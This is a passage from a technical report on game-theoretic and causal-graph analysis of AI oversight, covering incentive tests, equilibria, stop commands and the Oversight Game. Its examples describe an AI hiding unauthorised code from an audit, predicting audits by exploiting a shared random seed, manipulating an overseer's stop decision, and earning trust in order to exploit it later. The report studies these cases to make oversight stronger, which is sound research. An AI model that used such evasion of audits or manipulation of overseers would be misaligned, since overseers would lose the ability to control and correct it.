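Antos and Pfeffer turn the theorem into an algorithm for simplifying games. The algorithm checks every decision for the four patterns. It replaces any decision that has none with a uniformly random chance node and deletes the arrows into it. It then deletes arrows from observations that players can ignore, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. Its running time grows polynomially with the size of the graph, and the order in which it considers decisions doesn't affect the result. Antos and Pfeffer prove that every Nash equilibrium of the simplified game, with the replaced decisions made at random, is also an equilibrium of the original.

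Antos and Pfeffer illustrate this with a card game. Player A sees a card that is high, medium or low and tells player B what it is, truthfully or not. B wins $10 for guessing the card. A gets $10, $5 or $2 if B guesses high, medium or low, whatever the card is. A third player, C, also sees the card and wins $10 for predicting B's guess, and B sees C's prediction before guessing. Neither A's nor C's payoff depends on the card, so Antos and Pfeffer conclude that neither will base their choice on it and that B will ignore them both. The game tree, which has 27 leaves, then splits into two trees with 9 leaves each. With *n* players like C, the original tree has 3ⁿ⁺² leaves, while the simplified game needs *n* + 1 trees with 9 leaves each.

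But the card game has another equilibrium, which the simplified game lacks. Suppose C always names the true card, B copies C, and both ignore A. B is then always right. C also wins every time, and would still win if it named a different card, because B would copy that instead. So nobody gains by deviating. B wins $10 every time in this equilibrium, compared with an average of $3.33 in the simplified game if the three cards are equally likely. C has no incentive either to lie or to tell the truth, even though B's winnings depend on which it does.

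Milch and Koller (2008), in *Ignorable Information in Multi-Agent Scenarios*, study when one can remove information from a player's view without creating false equilibria. They call a removal "safe" if every equilibrium of the reduced game is also an equilibrium of the original, so a safe removal can still lose equilibria. In the referral game, removing the AI's view of the state is safe, but it eliminates the only equilibria in which the overseer refers a case. A safe removal can therefore help to find one equilibrium of the original game, but not to show that something is absent from all of them.

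Antos and Pfeffer recognise other limits. They say it isn't clear that people ignore information that doesn't affect their own payoffs. Their method also doesn't show how much a pattern is worth to a player, and a pattern can be present in the graph but have no effect given the actual payoffs.

The patterns are still useful for finding motives that a modeller might overlook. In one example, an employer hires an agent for two tasks without knowing whether the agent is good or bad. Only good agents like to work hard. The employer sees how the first task went before making an offer for the second. The algorithm finds that the agent can use its effort on the first task both to manipulate the employer and to signal to them. Antos and Pfeffer interpret the manipulation as a bad agent working hard on the first task to earn trust, then exploiting that trust on the second.

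The algorithm also finds a revealing pattern for the employer, whose first offer affects what it learns about the agent. If the offer is too generous, both types may work hard and the employer learns little, while a more moderate offer can reveal which type the agent is. An overseer designing a test for an AI faces a similar choice, because a test that every AI has good reason to pass doesn't distinguish trustworthy AIs from the rest.

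*PyCID* (Fox, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) describes a Python library that implements many of these methods. The library applies the four incentive tests to diagrams with a single decision, and finds reasoning patterns and equilibria in diagrams with several players. The paper lists incentives for several agents as a likely extension. Users can already combine the two parts by finding an equilibrium, fixing the other players' rules and measuring the remaining player's incentives. The equilibrium searches that the paper demonstrates find only equilibria in which no player randomises. In the version of the referral game where a referral to team 2 earns the AI 0.9, such a search would find only equilibria in which the overseer keeps every case.

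PyCID can also generate random diagrams, which Fox and colleagues suggest using to look for counterexamples to conjectures. That would be a sensible way to check proposed incentive tests for games.

### Shared randomness and other hidden causes

Even with the other players' policies fixed, the soundness argument also depends on Everitt and colleagues' assumption that the noise in each variable is independent of the noise in all the others. In a game, this means that any players who randomise do so independently.

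Suppose an overseer audits one of two files at random, and an AI hides unauthorised code in one of them. The AI gets 1 if the overseer audits the other file and 0 otherwise. The AI also sees the job's start time. In the diagram, the start time's only connection is an arrow into the AI's decision, so the test shows that the AI can't gain from knowing it.

But if the overseer's software uses the start time as the seed for its random number generator, an AI that knows how the generator works can predict every audit, which raises its payoff from 0.5 to 1. The overseer still audits each file half the time, so nobody could detect the problem from the audit frequencies. The diagram should have had an arrow from the start time to the overseer's choice, and with that arrow the test no longer rules out the incentive. If the AI saw some other output of the same generator instead, the diagram would need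 a new node for the seed, with arrows into both that output and the overseer's choice.

A single player can create the same kind of dependence between its own decisions. The policies considered so far randomise separately at each decision. Under a *mixed* policy, the player randomly picks a complete plan at the start and follows it throughout, so its decisions can be correlated even if it doesn't remember one when making the other.

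Some games have no equilibrium unless a player can use the same source of randomness for several decisions. In an example that Hammond and colleagues adapt, the first player makes two yes-or-no decisions, doesn't see the first when making the second, and loses 2 if they differ. The second player tries to guess whether both are yes or both are no. To keep the second player guessing, the first must choose "both yes" and "both no" equally often. If it randomises each decision separately, the two then differ at least half the time, and it would do better to always choose the same matching pair. The game does have an equilibrium if the first player can toss one coin and use the result for both decisions.

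Hammond and colleagues represent the coin as an extra parent of both decisions, and use a larger version of the game to show what this does to the graph. Call the two decisions A and B. A third player makes a decision D₃, and a fourth player sees a variable X that depends on A and D₃. The fourth player's payoff depends on B. The coin creates the path

D₃ → X ← A ← coin → B → fourth player's utility.

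Without the coin, A is unrelated to B, so observing X doesn't help the fourth player. The coin links A to B, so X, as evidence about A, is also evidence about B. To interpret that evidence, the fourth player has to know how the third player behaves. The coin can therefore give X value of information and make the third player's decision rule relevant to the fourth player's, although the original graph rules out both.

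Different players can also share a coin. Suppose both players in the push-or-wait game see the same coin toss. If it lands heads, the AI pushes ahead and the overseer gives way. If it lands tails, the AI waits and the overseer intervenes. Neither player gains by deviating, and each gets 2 on average, compared with 1.5 when they toss separate coins. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium, and Fox develops two versions of it for MAIDs. If the overseer follows the coin but the AI can't see it, the AI can get only 1.5, so seeing the coin is worth 0.5 to the AI. A diagram without an arrow from the coin to the overseer's choice would rule out this gain.

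Players may be correlated even without a coin. If an overseer monitors an AI with a copy of it, the two have had the same training, so they may make the same mistakes or choose the same option when they have no reason to prefer one. A d-separation test can then give the wrong answer if the diagram treats their decisions as independent given what each observes. Adding a common parent for the two decisions before applying the test fixes this, but the test then usually rules out less.

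The test for instrumental control incentives doesn't have this weakness. It relies on directed paths rather than d-separation, and a hidden common cause adds no directed path from the AI's decision to anything else. The proof also considers each possible setting of the noise separately, so it holds even if the noise in different variables is correlated. If no directed path runs from the AI's decision through a variable to the AI's utility, the AI has no instrumental control incentive on that variable, even if it shares a random seed with its overseer.

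## Stating an oversight guarantee

Suppose a developer writes in a safety report that "the AI has no incentive to influence the stop decision." Even if "incentive" means an instrumental control incentive, the sentence can have at least four meanings because it doesn't specify which payoffs and policies it covers.

| The AI has no incentive to influence the stop decision … | What the developer must know | What would refute it |
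|---|---|---|
| whatever the payoffs and policies | Every arrow in the graph | A directed path from the AI's decision through the stop decision to the AI's utility |
| with these payoffs, in every equilibrium | The arrows, probabilities and payoffs, and a fact about all the equilibria | One equilibrium with the incentive |
| with these payoffs, in the equilibrium we expect | The arrows, probabilities and payoffs, one equilibrium, and a reason to expect it | Evidence that the players follow other policies |
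| with these payoffs, in some equilibrium | The arrows, probabilities and payoffs, and one equilibrium | A proof that every equilibrium has the incentive |

As long as the game has an equilibrium, each claim implies the ones below it.

### What each claim is worth

The claim about all payoffs and policies is the most useful to an overseer because it follows from the graph alone and holds even if the overseer is irrational. But it covers only payoffs that depend solely on the variables with arrows into the utility node. If training has produced an AI that cares about being stopped, there is an arrow from the stop decision to its utility, even if the developer's graph omits it. Basing the stop decision on a timer or on evidence the AI can't affect is safer because it cuts the path earlier, though a timer won't stop an AI for misbehaving.

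A claim about every equilibrium can hold even when the graph admits the incentive. The strict-overseer game, constructed on the oversight diagram for this report, is an example. The state is safe with probability 0.6, and the overseer sees only the AI's report. The AI gets 1 whenever it continues. The overseer gets 1 if the AI continues in a safe state, loses 9 if it continues in a risky one, and gets 0 for stopping it. The overseer therefore lets the AI continue only if the state is at least 90% likely to be safe.

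The AI sends whichever report gives it the best chance of continuing. If that chance were above zero, the overseer would have to be at least 90% sure of safety after every report the AI sends. That is impossible when only 60% of states are safe. So in every equilibrium the overseer stops the AI after every report, and the AI has no incentive to influence the decision.

This guarantee depends on the numbers. If 95% of states were safe, the game would have an equilibrium where the AI always writes "safe" and the overseer would stop it only if it wrote "risky", so the incentive would be present. The guarantee is also of little use to anyone who needs the AI to do work.

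A claim about the expected equilibrium is only as reliable as the reason for expecting that equilibrium. But in a game like this one, a developer can check part of the claim directly. Whether the AI can influence the stop decision depends on how the overseer would react to each report, not on which reports the AI sends. If the overseer is an automated monitor, developers can test its reactions by running it on reports the AI has never written.

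The claim that the incentive is absent in some equilibrium is worth little. It shows that the players could stay in such an equilibrium, but not that they will reach it or that the overseer would want to be in it. The claim is true of the report game, for example, because the overseer ignores the AI in the random-report equilibrium.

### When the incentive is wanted

Now suppose the developer writes, "The AI responds to the stop command." The developer is claiming a response incentive, which no graph can establish. If the AI's payoff is the same whatever happens, every policy is optimal, including ignoring the command. So for any graph, some payoffs remove the incentive, and the graph can show only that the incentive is possible.

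| The AI has an incentive to respond to the stop command … | What the developer must know | What would refute it | What it is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| whatever the payoffs and policies | Nothing, since the claim is false | Constant payoffs | Nothing |
| with these payoffs, in every equilibrium | The full model and a fact about all equilibria | One equilibrium in which ignoring the command is optimal | A great deal, if the model is right |
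| with these payoffs, in the equilibrium we expect | The full model and a reason to expect that equilibrium | The same, in the equilibrium the players actually reach | As much as the prediction |
| with some payoffs, in some equilibrium | The arrows | No directed path from the command to the AI's decision once useless observations are gone | It shows that the design doesn't make a response impossible |

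Another constructed example shows what it takes to get from the last row to the second. It has the same probabilities and payoffs as the report game, but the roles are swapped. The overseer sees the state and sends "go" or "stop", and the AI sees only the command and continues or halts.

As in the report game, the commands can be truthful, random or reversed in equilibrium. The AI obeys truthful commands, always continues after random ones, and does the opposite of reversed ones. It has a response incentive in both the truthful and reversed cases, so a useful guarantee has to specify how the AI will respond.

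Now suppose the AI loses more than 1 whenever it disobeys. It can gain at most 1 by disobeying, so it obeys every command the overseer actually sends. But there is still a Nash equilibrium in which the overseer always says "go" and the AI would continue even after "stop". The overseer has no reason to say "stop", because the AI would ignore it, and the AI never incurs the penalty, because it never receives that command.

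Trembling-hand perfection excludes this equilibrium because, if the overseer occasionally sends "stop" by mistake, the AI does worse by ignoring it. Drills, in which the overseer sends each command some of the time, have the same effect. If the AI knows the overseer will do this, it obeys both commands in every Nash equilibrium. This is a reason to include stop commands in training, because an AI can't learn from a penalty that never occurs.

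### Why an average over equilibria can mislead

A developer who can't establish a claim for every equilibrium might report an average instead. Hammond and colleagues' insurance model shows why this is risky. Before the ban on charging existing customers more than new ones, 0%, 28.8%, 43.2% or 72% of customers switch insurer, depending on the equilibrium. After the ban, customers of the cheaper insurer have no reason to leave, so either nobody switches or 43.2% do. With equal weights, the average falls from 36% to 21.6%. Hammond and colleagues conclude that this drop of 14.4 percentage points confirms the regulator's prediction that fewer customers would switch.

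There are eight ways to pair an outcome before the ban with one after it, and the changes in percentage points are as follows:

| Switching before the ban | Change if nobody switches afterwards | Change if 43.2% switch afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | +43.2 |
| 28.8% | −28.8 | +14.4 |
| 43.2% | −43.2 | 0 |
| 72% | −72 | −28.8 |

Switching rises in two of the eight pairs and stays the same in two more. No pair shows a fall of 14.4 points, though one shows a rise of that size. Nothing in the game justifies weighting the outcomes equally. Bertschinger and colleagues warn of the same problem in measuring the value of information, because when a game has several equilibria, it is arbitrary which "before" is compared with which "after".

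An assumption about behaviour gives a better answer than the average here. Before the ban, customers who are willing to shop around are indifferent between switching and staying at both insurers, but afterwards only those at the more expensive insurer are. If each group keeps its old habit whenever it is indifferent, switching falls by 28.8 points when the cheaper insurer's customers used to switch, and otherwise stays the same. So "switching won't rise if indifferent customers keep their habits" is true in this model, and someone could check the condition by studying customers.

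Some claims need no such condition. The average loss of about £29 per customer is the same in all eight pairs, because indifferent customers lose nothing by going either way. (All these figures use the paper's prices after the ban, which, as noted earlier, don't seem to be an equilibrium.)

### The cost of checking every equilibrium

Showing that an incentive is absent from every equilibrium requires either finding all the equilibria or proving something that holds for all of them. The argument for the strict-overseer game took a few lines, but no fast method is known for games in general. Gilboa and Zemel (1989) showed in *Nash and correlated equilibria* that it is typically NP-hard to decide whether a game has a Nash equilibrium with a given property, such as one that gives every player at least a certain payoff. A fast general method for an NP-hard problem would also give a fast method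 for every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly.

Conitzer and Sandholm (2002), in *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria*, derive many such results from one construction, which turns a logical formula with *n* variables into a two-player game. The formula is a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of several literals to be true, where a literal is a variable or its negation. Each player names a literal, a variable or a clause, or opts out. The payoffs work like this:

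- Two players who name literals get 1 each, unless the literals contradict each other, in which case each loses 2.
- A player who names a variable or a clause gets 2 if the other names a literal that doesn't belong to it, but only 2 − *n* if the literal does belong to it.
- A player who opts out gets 1 if the other doesn't, and 0 if both do.
- In every other case, a player who hasn't opted out loses 2.

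Both players opting out is always an equilibrium. In any other equilibrium, both players choose at random among the same *n* literals, one for each variable, which together assign every variable a truth value. If a player named some variable's literals too rarely, the other would gain by naming that variable. If the literals failed to satisfy some clause, either player would gain by naming that clause. So a second equilibrium exists exactly when the formula can be satisfied, and deciding whether it can is NP-hard.

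It is therefore NP-hard to tell whether a game has more than one equilibrium, or whether a player takes a particular action in at least one of them. Counting the equilibria is at least as hard as counting the assignments that satisfy a Boolean formula.

The construction can also be used to show that incentives are hard to check, though the argument is this report's own. Suppose two outsiders play Conitzer and Sandholm's game while an AI sends an overseer a report of "safe" or "risky". The overseer gets 1 for continuing after "safe" or stopping after "risky". The AI gets 1 if the overseer continues and the second outsider hasn't opted out, and 0 otherwise.

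If no assignment satisfies the formula, the outsiders opt out in every equilibrium, so the AI always gets 0 and has no incentive to influence the overseer. If some assignment does satisfy it, then in some equilibrium neither outsider opts out, the overseer follows the reports, and the AI gains by writing "safe". Deciding whether every equilibrium lacks the incentive is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether a formula has no satisfying assignment. This holds even when each player makes only one decision and we know every number in the game.

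MAIDs can make the problem harder, because a small diagram can represent a very large game. Fox, MacDermott and colleagues prove in *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) that even checking whether a given policy profile is a Nash equilibrium is coNP-complete when the graph resembles a tree, which makes it as hard as showing that a logical formula can't be satisfied. For other graphs it is harder still, because even calculating one expected utility can be difficult.

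They also identify easier cases, where one can find an equilibrium quickly because no loop connects the players' decision rules, each decision has few observations, and best responses are easy to test. The report game has such a loop, but it disappears if the overseer sees the state in a log. Finding one equilibrium still doesn't reveal what happens in the others.

All these results concern the worst case as games grow, and the small games in this report are easy to solve. The same questions are also easier to answer for correlated equilibria, in which players may act on shared random signals. Gilboa and Zemel show that answering them takes only polynomial time when the game is written out as a table of payoffs. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, so if an unsafe AI is rarely left running in every correlated equilibrium, the same is true of every Nash equilibrium. A design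 that meets this standard in every Nash equilibrium can still fail the test for correlated equilibria, because that test includes outcomes the players couldn't reach without shared signals.

### Declaring how the players choose an equilibrium

One alternative to checking every equilibrium is to make the choice of equilibrium part of the model. *Equilibrium Causal Games* (Dadgostari and Nazemi, 2026) defines a game that includes a rule for selecting an equilibrium, alongside its players, payoffs and information. An intervention can change how a variable behaves, a payoff, the set of players or the selection rule, and one then solves the game again.

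The best argument for this approach is that any prediction about a game with several equilibria needs a selection rule anyway. Stating the rule lets other people criticise it and lets a developer ask what would happen under a different one, for example if training started from a model that already reports honestly.

The main objection is that the rule may have no more support than the prediction it produces. In the report game, two reasonable rules lead to opposite conclusions about whether the AI has an incentive to influence the overseer. It does have one if the players reach an equilibrium with the highest payoff.

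Suppose instead that both players start by choosing almost at random and gradually make fewer mistakes, as in a quantal response equilibrium. At first there is only one equilibrium, in which the AI sends both reports equally often whatever the state. Others appear later, but this one persists and turns into the random-report equilibrium, where the incentive is absent.

Dadgostari and Nazemi's results don't settle which selection rule to use. They limit their results to games that are "selection-stable", and their graphical test for independence requires the equations for each group of interdependent variables to have a unique solution, so every rule would select the same one.

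### Predictions that hold whatever the players know

Another approach is to look for conclusions that don't depend on the equilibrium or on exactly what each player knows. *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games* (Bergemann and Morris, 2016) characterises every outcome that could arise in equilibrium if the players have at least some specified information. This suits AI oversight, because developers often don't know what a model has worked out or which channels it could use to communicate.

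The strict-overseer game shows how such a prediction works. Let *p* be the probability that the state is safe and the AI continues, and *q* the probability that the state is risky and the AI continues. The overseer lets the AI continue only when the expected payoff isn't negative, so on average

*p* − 9*q* ≥ 0.

Since *p* can't exceed 0.6, *q* can't exceed 1/15. The AI therefore continues in at most one in six risky states. This bound holds whatever the AI knows, wants or reports, and whatever other evidence the overseer receives.

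The claim that the AI has no incentive to influence the overseer is much less robust. Suppose a third party chooses one of six passwords at random, tells it to the overseer, and tells it to the AI only when the state is safe. In a risky state, the AI guesses correctly one time in six. After a correct password, the state is exactly 90% likely to be safe, so the overseer is willing to let the AI continue. The AI therefore has an incentive to influence the stop decision by giving the right password. The bound on *q* still holds, and *q* equals it here.

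Fox and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in a hiring game with costless signals. Without a mediator, the employer never hires anyone, and the worker gets 0 and the employer 6. If a mediator tells only hard-working applicants which signal to send, the worker's average payoff rises to 3.5 and the employer's to 6.5.

Requiring the overseer to have specific evidence can narrow a prediction. Bergemann and Morris show that more information shrinks the set of possible outcomes in *Bayes Correlated Equilibrium and the Comparison of Information Structures*, an earlier version of the work. In the strict-overseer game, a check that catches 90% of risky states without false alarms lowers the maximum *q* from 6.7% to 4%, but a check that catches only half doesn't lower it. When the weaker check finds nothing, the overseer needs less reassurance from other sources before letting the AI continue.

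The main objection to this approach is that its predictions can be too weak to use. In the report game, where both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the same reasoning doesn't rule out the AI continuing in every risky state. The predictions also cover only what happens, while an incentive can depend on how a player would react to something that never happens. Still, a limit on how often a risky AI keeps running may be more useful to an overseer than a claim about the AI's incentives.

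### The Oversight Game

A designer who can influence the payoffs can try to align the AI's interests with the overseer's. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) studies this option. It keeps a trained AI's behaviour fixed and adds a layer that decides when to involve a human. At each step, the layer chooses "play" (act without help) or "ask", and the human chooses "trust" or "oversee". Neither sees the other's choice first. The human can change the AI's action or shut the AI down only if the layer asks and the human oversees. Otherwise the AI's original action goes ahead.

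Overman and Bayati assume that the game is a Markov potential game. This means that whenever one player changes its policy, its expected total reward changes by exactly as much as a function Φ that both players share. Each player's expected total reward then has two parts:

V_AI = Φ(π_AI, π_H) + U_AI(π_H)

V_H = Φ(π_AI, π_H) + U_H(π_AI)

The AI's own policy affects V_AI only through Φ. There is also an "ask-burden" assumption that U_H never falls when the AI switches from asking to playing, so this part of the human's reward doesn't rise when the AI asks more often.

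Their main theorem is that if the AI gains by switching from "ask" to "play" in some state, the human doesn't lose. This is because the switch leaves U_AI unchanged, so the AI can gain only if Φ rises. The human's reward changes by the rise in Φ plus the change in U_H, and neither is negative.

The simplest way to satisfy both assumptions is to give the AI layer and the human the same reward. Overman and Bayati use a shared reward with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing. As they acknowledge, sharing the reward makes the theorem trivial, because anything that benefits one player benefits the other equally.

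They also describe a version with different rewards, in which the human can only shut the AI down. But this version assumes that the AI's proposed action is worth at least as much to the human as to the AI, which comes close to assuming the conclusion.

If the rewards are approximately the same, the guarantee weakens quickly. Suppose each player's reward differs from a shared reward by at most κ per step, and future rewards are discounted by a factor γ each step. A switch to "play" that benefits the AI can then reduce the human's total discounted reward by up to 4κ/(1 − γ), which is 40 when γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.1.

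Overman and Bayati first tested the shared reward in a small grid world. After the AI had learned an efficient route to a goal, the researchers put lava in three places along it. The penalty was 50 for an unsafe action and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. When the human intervened, the system chose a safe move at random. At the start of training, both players intervened about half the time and about 15% of actions were unsafe. By the end, they intervened 28.2% of the time, and the AI still reached the goal while avoiding the lava entirely.

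In the second experiment, two copies of a language model with about 30 billion parameters played the AI layer and the human. The 144 tasks involved software tools and ambiguous instructions, such as a request to place a trade that didn't specify the amount. The researchers trained the models on 114 tasks and tested them on the other 30. The average test reward across ten runs rose from about −20 to 8.4.

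| | AI asks | "Human" oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Risky states | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Safe states | 3.9% | 2.7% |

These are impressive results for two models that learned separately. But the shared reward doesn't remove the bad equilibrium. Take a single risky state where the AI's original action is unsafe and oversight would prevent it. With the costs from the grid world, both players get the following reward, as calculated here:

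| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| AI plays | −50 | −50.1 |
| AI asks | −50.1 | −0.2 |

If the human trusts, asking has no benefit and lowers the AI's payoff by 0.1. If the AI plays, overseeing has no benefit and lowers the human's payoff by 0.1. So "play" and "trust" form an equilibrium, however large the penalty for unsafe actions. The main theorem holds in this equilibrium too. Because the human isn't overseeing, both the AI and the human gain when the AI plays instead of asking.

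The payoffs make this equilibrium easy to escape. Asking is better for the AI whenever the human oversees more than 0.2% of the time, and overseeing is better for the human whenever the AI asks more than 0.2% of the time. Learning is therefore likely to end in the safe equilibrium if the AI starts by asking half the time and the human by overseeing half the time. This is a good argument for choosing such payoffs, but it only covers the equilibrium we expect, not every equilibrium.

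Whether the graph supports the developer's original sentence depends on how many steps the sentence covers. Within one step of the Oversight Game, there is no path from the AI's choice to the human's, so the graph rules out any incentive for the AI to influence the human's choice. Over several steps, the AI's choice can change the next state, which the human sees, so the graph admits an incentive to influence later oversight.

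The biggest limitation is that the designer chooses the reward for the added layer, not the goals of the AI underneath. If the layer plays, the human can't intervene. Overman and Bayati present their work as a complement to methods for monitoring an AI that may be working against its overseers. A shared payoff also doesn't always make an AI defer: in the partially observable off-switch game, the AI can fail to defer when it and the human know different things.

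### A correct graph, a common prior and rational play

Every version of the guarantee assumes that the graph is correct. If the stop command passes through a program that the AI can modify, the graph needs an arrow from the AI's decision to the command's effect. Without that arrow, even the strongest claim in the first table can be false.

The claims about equilibria also assume a common prior, meaning that the players share the same correct probabilities for the state. Bergemann and Morris make this assumption too. Suppose the overseer in the strict-overseer game believes that 95% of states are safe when only 60% are. If the reports carry no information, the overseer lets the AI continue every time, and *q* is 40% instead of at most 6.7%.

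Finally, these claims assume rational play, meaning that each player does the best it can given what the others actually do. The graphical test for instrumental control incentives does not depend on this assumption or on a common prior, which is a strong reason to use it when the graph allows.

Real AI agents may influence one another in ways that have little to do with best responses. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes bad behaviour that seems to have spread through a swarm of agents via a message board. It says the strength of this effect isn't yet clear, because agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.
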